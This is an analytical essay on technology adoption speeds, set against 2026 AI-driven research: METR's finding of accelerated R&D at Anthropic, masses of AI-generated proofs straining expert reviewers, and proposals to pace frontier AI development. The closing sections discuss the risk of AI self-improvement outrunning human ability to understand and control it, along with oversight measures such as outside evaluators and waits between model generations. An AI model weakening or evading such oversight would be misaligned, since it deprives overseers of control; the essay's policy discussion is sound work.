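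A technology can spread slowly even if people adapt to it quickly. The World Economic Forum (2018) points out that the telephone needed a huge network of wires, and that each new subscriber made it more useful to the others. Radio needed no wires to the home. ITIF's *Technology Feels Like It’s Accelerating* notes that many potential customers were also too poor to buy a telephone in its early years. Adoption times depend on cost, infrastructure and usefulness as well as on how long people need to learn and adjust, so higher wages alone could shorten them.

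### The sceptics' comparisons

Bob Seidensticker, who spent 25 years in the computer industry, lists "Products Are Adopted Faster" among nine myths about technology in his book *Future Hype* (2006). CIO Insight's *Slow Down, You Move Too Fast* (2006) quotes his claim that radio, television, the personal computer and the internet "took similar amounts of time to mature". The times taken to go from 10 to 50 percent adoption roughly support him for radio, colour television and the internet. The computer took longer, which further weakens the case for acceleration.

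*The Illusion of Acceleration* (2024) makes the same comparison over a longer stretch. Radio took six years to go from a quarter to three quarters of American households and television took five, but the personal computer took 15. The early data are rough, since this paper has radio taking six years to go from 10 to 25 percent, while *The Spread of Technology since 1900* has it going from 10 to 50 percent in five. But the gap between the computer and the other two is much larger than that disagreement.

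Seidensticker also blames the press for confusing when a technology becomes popular with when it was invented. High-definition television, for instance, had existed since the early 1980s but still seemed new two decades later (LaVigne, *The Laws of Hype*, 2006). This confusion hides the long period in which hardly anyone uses a product. Seidensticker also lists the telegraph, photography, anaesthesia and many other inventions from 1810 to 1860, but that list shows how many important things people invented, not how fast they took them up. The Register's *Future hype* (2006) credits him with "partially rebutting" the claims of acceleration, which seems fair.

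ITIF's best comparison is also with radio, which went from 10 percent of American households in 1925 to 68 percent a decade later. Television reached half of homes within eight years of going on sale. ITIF then lists recent products that had not come near half of homes by 2019: home robots (on sale since 2002), Fitbit activity trackers (2007), consumer 3D printers (2010) and virtual-reality goggles (2015). A chart of successes leaves out slow products like these, though the goggles had been on sale for only four years. ITIF's similar list of technologies that the consultancy Gartner promoted in 2000 is less convincing, because ITIF counts biometrics among those still not in widespread use, but by 2019 many people were unlocking their phones with a fingerprint or their face.

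ITIF argues that technology changed faster in the early twentieth century than it does now. American utilities generated 2 billion kilowatt-hours in 1902 and 69 billion in 1926, so output doubled in less than five years on average. But any successful technology grows very quickly from a small base, so these figures show that rapid change is not new, but not that it was faster then.

*The Illusion of Acceleration* offers an explanation for both the speed-up and the exceptions. Innovations come in waves, such as electrification and then information technology. At the start of a wave, people lack the infrastructure and habits that the new products need. Each product that succeeds makes the next one easier to adopt, so adoption is slow early in a wave and fast near its end. This would make the speed of adoption cyclical. It fits the computer, which spread slowly, and the video recorder, which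 spread quickly in the same years but belonged to a different wave. The explanation is plausible but largely untested, because there are only two waves to compare.

Fast adoption is also a poor sign of importance. The electric carving knife reached a third of American households in about seven years, and the electric blender took three times as long. Many people later gave up the knife, and far more homes now have a blender. People hardly had to adapt to the electric knife because they already knew how to carve and had a socket in the kitchen.

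### Fifteen technologies in 166 countries

Charts of American households cover one rich country and only the products the chart makers selected. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) covers 15 major technologies in 166 countries over two centuries, in fields such as transport, telecommunications, steel, electricity and health care. It estimates the adoption lag, the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a given country. The lag averaged 47 years, with a standard deviation of 39 years.

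Most arrival dates had to be inferred from later data, such as the number of machines in use. The model used for this assumes that the first versions of a new technology raise productivity a lot and later versions add less, so growth is fast at first and then slows. The bend in a country's growth curve therefore indicates how long ago the technology arrived. This method gave precise and plausible lags for about two thirds of the 1,278 technology-country pairs with enough data.

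Newer technologies reached countries after shorter lags than older ones did. Lags fell throughout the two centuries, starting long before computers or modern globalisation. This is much better evidence of acceleration than the popular chart. If a technology reached a country only recently, the record may be too short to estimate its lag, which could make the newest lags look too short. But that problem cannot explain why lags were already falling among nineteenth-century technologies.

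The study also suggests that people do not adapt at one natural speed. Japan greatly shortened its adoption lags between the mid-nineteenth and mid-twentieth centuries, and the fast-growing East Asian economies did the same after 1950. Because people in these countries had no more hours in the day than before, investment, trade, schooling and government policy are more likely causes.

An adoption lag ends when a technology first arrives in a country, not when most people use it. Comin and Hobijn call this arrival the "extensive margin" and the amount of use after it the "intensive margin". A country with one railway line has adopted railways, even if nearly everyone still travels on foot. Lags can therefore shrink because engineers and investors bring in new machines sooner, while most people take as long as ever to reorganise their lives around them.

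### Trying AI and reorganising around it

The same distinction matters for AI. More than a billion people now use it, and ChatGPT attracted users extremely quickly. *The Illusion of Acceleration* explains ChatGPT's success with five factors from the sociologist Everett Rogers: it was better or cheaper than the alternatives, fitted existing habits such as typing into a box, was simple to use, was free to try, and was so widely discussed that people could easily see others using it.

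All five factors made it easy to start, but the number of users is a poor measure of how much their work has changed. Suppose 60 percent of workers use an AI tool, each for 20 minutes of a 40-hour week. Workers then use AI for only half a percent of all working hours. If the same workers used it for 20 hours a week, that share would be 60 times higher with no change in the number of users.

Reorganising work around a new technology usually takes more than spending extra hours using it. A doctor can start drafting letters with a chatbot in an afternoon, but before a hospital lets AI read its scans, it has to decide who checks the results, who is liable for mistakes and what its radiologists will do instead. Rogers found that innovations spread fastest when an authority imposes them and slowest when a group must decide together. A manager can order staff to use a chatbot, but changes to professional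 rules, insurance and training need agreement from many people.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor separate progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and from the spread of those products through the economy. They think the products will spread only as fast as people, organisations and institutions can change, however quickly the models improve. They therefore expect the largest economic effects to take decades.

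The electrification of factories is the usual example of slow adoption. Many owners first replaced their steam engine with one large electric motor and changed nothing else, which brought modest gains. The large gains came decades later because engineers had to redesign the factory, giving each machine its own motor and rearranging the building to suit the flow of work.

There are good reasons to think AI will spread faster than electricity did. It reaches users through phones and computers they already own, so buildings don't need new wiring. It can also do some of the work of adapting a company to it, such as writing the software that connects it to the company's records or teaching the staff. And new companies can organise themselves around AI from the start and take customers from older ones, just as new factories could immediately use a layout suited to electric power. Narayanan and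 Kapoor's argument is strongest where laws, professional bodies or worried customers insist on human judgement, and weaker in businesses such as software, where newcomers can start without permission.

Even if they are right, "the speed of people and institutions" can change. Institutions can revise their rules, and they may be getting quicker at it.

### Phosphorus and radium

The writer Jason Crawford argues that societies have become better at adapting, even relative to the faster pace of change. He compares two industrial poisons that destroyed workers' jaws. Manufacturers began making matches with white phosphorus around 1830, and governments did not widely ban it until 1912, about 82 years later. Factories began using glowing radium paint on dials around 1914 and had stopped by 1960 or perhaps 1970, 46 to 56 years later.

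Crawford gives two reasons for the improvement. Scientists now detect problems earlier. For example, they discovered that certain chemicals were damaging the ozone layer in time to avoid the worst harm. Modern societies can also respond faster because of quick communications, good transport and flexible factories. Both reasons are plausible, and they weaken any argument that depends on adaptation time being constant.

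The two poisons are weak evidence because, as with the adoption chart, the result depends on which end date is used. Finland banned white phosphorus matches in 1872, only 42 years after their introduction, which is faster than the world gave up radium paint. Some twentieth-century cases were also slow. Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923, and the United States did not ban it for ordinary road vehicles until 1996. Crawford says he chose his examples from memory and may have favoured those that fit his argument.

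Even at face value, the comparison implies that people are only slowly getting faster at dealing with hazards. Radium paint came 84 years after phosphorus matches, and the response to it took between a third and almost half less time. At that rate, the time needed to deal with a hazard halves every 100 to 150 years. If the number of significant changes doubled every decade, as the rate of progress does in Kurzweil's account, it would soon outpace this improvement.

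Crawford's examples are also about institutions, whereas Toffler worried mainly about the strain on individuals. A country can ban a poison quickly even while its citizens feel increasingly overwhelmed.

### Several adoptions at once

Adoption charts show how long each technology takes to spread, but the number that finish spreading each year also depends on how many are spreading at once. If M technologies are spreading at once and each takes T years, N = M/T of them finish each year. With six spreading at once and 30 years for each, one finishes every five years. If each takes only seven years, six finish every seven years. But if faster adoption also meant that people could handle only one technology at a time, only one would finish every seven years, and a chart of T would look the same in both seven-year cases.

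*The Spread of Technology since 1900* gives dates that allow a rough count of M. Between 1994 and 1996, computers, mobile phones, the internet and dishwashers were each in between 10 and 50 percent of American households. The mobile phone still took only six years to go from 10 to 50 percent, the same as colour television decades earlier. In the 1980s, the video recorder's two-year rise to half of all homes came at about the time microwave ovens were spreading and computers were starting to. Neither period shows obvious signs of crowding.

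These overlaps are a weak test, because some of the products made others easier to adopt. People who had learned to use a computer could go online with less effort. A dishwasher also takes almost no attention once installed. Four technologies at once is far below the limit in the earlier example, where up to twenty changes could each hold 5 percent of a society's attention. A limit of that size could therefore exist without ever having slowed the spread of a household appliance.

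If crowding slows adoption, T should rise with M. If twice as many technologies arrive together and each takes twice as long to spread, N stays the same and society has reached a cap. If each takes only a quarter longer, N still rises by 60 percent, so people are under some strain but have not reached a limit. The comparison would have to allow for prices and incomes, since a family that has just bought a computer may put off buying a phone for lack of money rather than attention.

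## AI-produced research and the people who judge it

Research is a better test than household appliances of whether a shortage of attention can hold back technological change. Appliances take too little attention to show this. In research, AI raised the output of a few fields during 2026 far faster than universities can train people to read it. Pace here means either technical performance (AI models' scores on test tasks) or research output (papers per month or solved problems). A solved problem counts as significant if specialists had already named it as an important open question.

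### Two years of progress in one

The best evidence on how fast AI itself is improving comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave METR access to internal data, including test scores for unreleased models. METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. Most of the METR staff involved concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

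The main published figure comes from an index that combines many test scores. According to METR, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the current acceleration to AI's help with the research, mainly as an assistant to human researchers, and ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the cause.

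The figure covers only tasks that a machine can grade, and METR warned that this could make the acceleration look larger than it is. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow. But the index has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' practical effects have grown. Outsiders cannot weigh these points themselves, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said the details could help others go faster.

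There are at least two rival explanations. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers get more done will also buy more computers to test their ideas. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45.

If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55 percent of their joint effect. METR had credited AI with about 80 percent of the acceleration, so AI's share would fall to about 44 percent. Tadepalli also puts AI's share below half, but he infers the extra computing from Anthropic's incentives, so his estimate needs data that the company has not published.

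The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suspects that AI progress sped up in a single jump. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced large-scale training in step-by-step reasoning. Anthropic's models sped up similarly only in late 2025, and each company's progress looks roughly steady before and after its own change. If Anthropic simply adopted the same kind of training later, its progress is now steady at a faster rate. Kurzweil's feedback loop requires the rate to keep rising, and one doubling does not show that it will.

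Anthropic's staff reported a much larger effect. In informal polls described in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, those with the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. If they were right and research as a whole went only twice as fast, Amdahl's law would imply that the parts AI did not speed up had taken about 45 percent of the original time. The comparison is rough because the staff compared their productivity with working without AI, while METR compared Anthropic with a period when its researchers already had some. Those parts also include waiting for experiments to run, so a shortage of human attention would explain only some of that time.

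Work outside the tests seems to be speeding up less. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from inside OpenAI and Google. It reports that between June and October, the length of the real tasks that OpenAI's systems could finish 80% of the time grew much more slowly than forecasts based on test scores implied.

METR's assessment took eleven weeks. If its conclusion is right, in that time Anthropic made as much progress as it would have made in about five months at its earlier pace.

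### 372 results in one day

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 AI-produced results in mathematics and related fields. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, finding answers even slightly better than those from a standard approximation method is very hard. The next day the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson listed about a dozen of the results on his blog, *Shtetl-Optimized*, and thought that any one could have been the result of the year in its area (Aaronson, 2026). As far as he could tell, no human yet understood more than a handful of the proofs.

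Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had been trying to prove the Unique Games Conjecture for as long as he had known her. Few people could have been better prepared to read the paper, but she found it impossible to read without AI help. It cited earlier work without explaining why that work applied, and when she asked OpenAI's Astra model for two of the proof's basic claims, the model had to piece them together from across the text. If a specialist needs three months to understand each result, understanding the whole release would take 93 years of specialists' time.

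An even longer proof followed on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. They had worked on it for six weeks. Alpöge released the proof as code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematical arguments, rather than as an ordinary paper. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives its length as 17.4 million lines. Someone who read one line every ten seconds for 2,000 hours a year would need about 24 years to finish.

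The same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Their solution was stronger than the one OpenAI had released in September. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* says the result would have been huge news if the Riemann proof had not overshadowed it.

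Aaronson noticed something similar in his own memory. The researcher Yupan Liu had just used AI to prove that QIP(2) = PSPACE, which means that exchanging only two messages with a quantum prover is as powerful as a much longer exchange. Aaronson wrote in a post on 25 November that as recently as 2025 this would have been one of the year's top results in complexity theory. Days after it appeared, he wrote, "I had to remind myself it had even happened". He had already explained in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that he could not write about every major result, and that he was covering that proof because the conjecture bears his name.

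Whether Liu's theorem was a significant change depends on how we define significance. If a significant change must get a fixed share of specialists' attention, as the relative cap assumes, the theorem counted for less in November 2026 than it would have in 2025. If it must answer a recognised open question, the theorem counts in full, and the number of such answers has jumped. Aaronson's remark is evidence that each result now gets less attention. It is weaker evidence of a limit on how many results people can notice, because he had noticed this one and could explain why it mattered.

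Some results also go out of date before people can study them. Theorists have long wanted to know how much harder it is to compute the permanent of an n-by-n table of numbers than to compute a similar quantity, the determinant. One measure is how large a determinant has to be to express the permanent. The best proven minimum grew with n² until October, when one of OpenAI's 372 results raised it to n³. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that on 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI proved that the required size grows faster than any power of n. This came seven weeks after the October proof, so a specialist who had set aside two months to study that proof would still have been working on it.

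### Rationing readers' time

Institutions that judge research have responded by limiting how much each person can submit. From 1 October 2026, arXiv allowed each submitter only two papers a month. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), called the limit a stopgap. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, whereas scientific publications as a whole have historically taken about 17 years to double. Moderators were also seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope".

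Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, the first month under the limit, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Only about 21,000 people submitting two papers each could produce that total. A limit per person can stop a few people from flooding the server, but it does little to slow growth that comes from more people submitting. The October figure does not show how many papers would have arrived without the limit.

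STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, limited authors to five submissions for its 2027 meeting. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and each needs a video of an author explaining the work. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The public list still showed 1,665 submissions in November, compared with about 800 in previous years. If three reviewers each spent a day on every paper, reviewing would take about 5,000 days, up from about 2,400. The committee lets reviewers use AI, which may save some of that time.

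The video requirement addresses the problem Simon saw in newspapers, where most of the time spent on information is the reader's. An author now has to spend time on each paper before asking anyone else to read it, and someone who does not understand a proof will struggle to explain it on camera.

Employers face the same problem when they compare candidates. Lance Fortnow's *How Will We Judge?* (2026) describes a proposal by a group of theory faculty that hiring committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, in addition to any earlier ones. The group also wants committees to test how well candidates understand those works.

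These rules don't limit research itself. OpenAI put its 372 results on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where no moderator or conference committee had to accept them. The rules protect the time of people who judge researchers. They matter most to researchers who need a publication, a place at a conference or a job, all of which an AI company can do without.

These responses are good evidence that expert readers had become scarce, but poor evidence about the number of significant results, because even a thin paper that answers no question anyone had asked takes up a moderator's time. Chu and Evans found that overloaded readers fall back on famous papers. Requiring authors to choose their own best work at least gives an unknown paper a chance of being read.

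### Checking without reading

Machines can do some of the checking that people don't have enough attention to do. In Lean, an author writes a theorem and its proof as code, and a small program checks that every step follows from the previous ones by fixed rules. People then have to read only the statement of the theorem and the definitions it uses, however long the proof is.

Checking the proof by computer saved a lot of work on the Riemann hypothesis. Not Boring's *Weekly Dose of Optimism #221* describes how dozens of volunteers compiled the proof's code and ran it through several independent checkers. Within 24 hours, the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, which maintain the Lean language and its mathematics library, had certified both the statement and the proof. Peer reviewers can take months or years to check a difficult paper of ordinary length.

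The task left to people is to make sure that the code states the right theorem. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard, quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, warned that people must check that a Lean proof "is proving the thing that you want it to be proving". A mistake in a definition could result in a valid proof of something else. Mathematicians know exactly how to state the Riemann hypothesis, but checking a new theory with hundreds of new definitions would take far more reading.

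The attention needed to check that a mathematical result is correct, then, can fall by a factor of thousands. An absolute cap could hold only if such a drop were impossible. Proof checkers can reduce the attention needed this much only where fixed rules settle the answer. Even among OpenAI's 372 results, only some came with Lean code. Matt Pines runs Physical Superintelligence, the company where an employee used Claude to prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. In UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem*, he points out that conclusions in physics still have to be tested by experiment.

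Mathematicians must also understand a proof, and most of that work remains after the proof has been checked. Aaronson accepts the proof of his own conjecture as correct without fully understanding it. On the Riemann hypothesis, the Stanford mathematician Brian Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" for Alpöge to release a proof that he did not fully understand himself. The mathematician Terence Tao had explained in March that people prize such problems because they expect a solution to require new mathematics or a new link between distant areas. A certificate of correctness gives people who want those ideas a reason to read the proof, but it doesn't explain the ideas. Understanding AI expects mathematicians to spend the next few months on the proof, while the Romanian article *Un matematician celebru este uluit de descoperirile recente făcute cu AI* says that full understanding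 of the recent proofs could take years.

People and machines can share this work too. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster way to find the cheapest network that connects a set of points. They wrote that AI had produced the main ideas and that they had checked the argument, then simplified and clarified it. AI can help with such explanations, as it did for Moshkovitz, though she still had to judge whether its answers made sense.

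### Who decides what matters

Almost all the famous results of autumn 2026 answered questions that people had asked long before. Mathematicians had 167 years to decide that the Riemann hypothesis mattered, and Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed their conjecture in 2009, so nobody had to work out in November whether these problems were important. When an AI system proves a theorem about a question nobody has asked, people will still have to judge whether it matters. As the famous problems run out, the count of solved problems may grow more slowly even if machines keep getting better at proving things.

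Machines could also learn to choose research questions, but in late 2026 they were much worse at this than at proofs. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's tests of this skill. Models had to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Training by trial and error works well when a computer can immediately check an answer, but the value of a new research direction may stay unclear for years. But these were only two tasks, and people have often underestimated how soon AI would learn a skill.

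A result can have effects even if no person judges it important. Once Lean has checked a theorem, an AI can use it in another proof without anyone reading the first one. The Riemann proof is especially useful for this because Tao thought it drew on much of modern number theory, and all of it is now in a form that machines can reuse. A practical new algorithm can spread similarly once a programmer adds it to widely used software.

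The public does not know which discoveries sped up Anthropic's progress, because the company redacted them, but customers will still use the resulting models. Some people inside the company did have to pay attention to those discoveries. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". For now, a small group of specialists can approve changes that affect a billion users, and that group may shrink.

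Mathematics is close to a best case for machine research because it needs no laboratory, computers can check the answers, and it had a long list of agreed problems. A few months of work in mathematics show that important results can multiply while the number of expert readers barely changes, so the supply of readers does not tightly cap such results in every field. That period is too short to show whether the surge will last, and it provides little evidence about medicine or law. The evidence on attention is also hard to interpret because arXiv and STOC changed their rules while output was still rising.

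### Slowing down on purpose

People may also slow change because they want to. In his 2012 chapter, Modis argued that society regulates trends that threaten to get out of control, such as deaths in car accidents, AIDS and overpopulation, often without anyone planning it. He suggested that opponents of nuclear power in the 1980s might have been reacting to how fast it was growing. The claim is hard to test because a supporter can count any slowdown as regulation and say that any trend that continues hasn't become threatening enough.

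People in the AI industry are deliberately trying to regulate its pace. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down in an essay of 12 September, while METR's staff were still studying his company. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports his warning that AI's growing ability to build its successors "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". He evidently does not expect people's limited understanding to slow AI by itself, so he wants rules.

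OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the September call. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and President Donald Trump opposed it. Amodei set out a more detailed plan in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which thezvi's *AI #197* describes as a five-part vision for legislation. He wants to require risk assessments and outside testing, with evaluators working inside the companies, and to let the government block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves.

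The proposed wait would work like the minimum time that Ord says every round of improvement needs. Even if all the other work took no time, a 60-day wait would allow at most six generations of models a year, and a 90-day wait would allow at most four. The effect would be smaller at today's speeds. If a new generation takes six months, adding 75 days to each would cut the number of generations per year by about 30 percent, or by less if companies used the wait to get ahead with other work. Each generation could also bring a larger improvement than the last, so the rule would limit how often new models appear more firmly than how much they improve.

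Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into stronger AI. The median forecast in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, was that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, or 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks. Anthropic's smaller experiments continue during the delay, and other companies have not stopped training.

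A rule that covered every leading company and applied to each new generation of models would have a much larger effect than a single delay by one company. To enforce it, a government would have to know when a company started using a new model in its research. Companies keep this secret, and METR could study it at Anthropic only because Anthropic gave it access.
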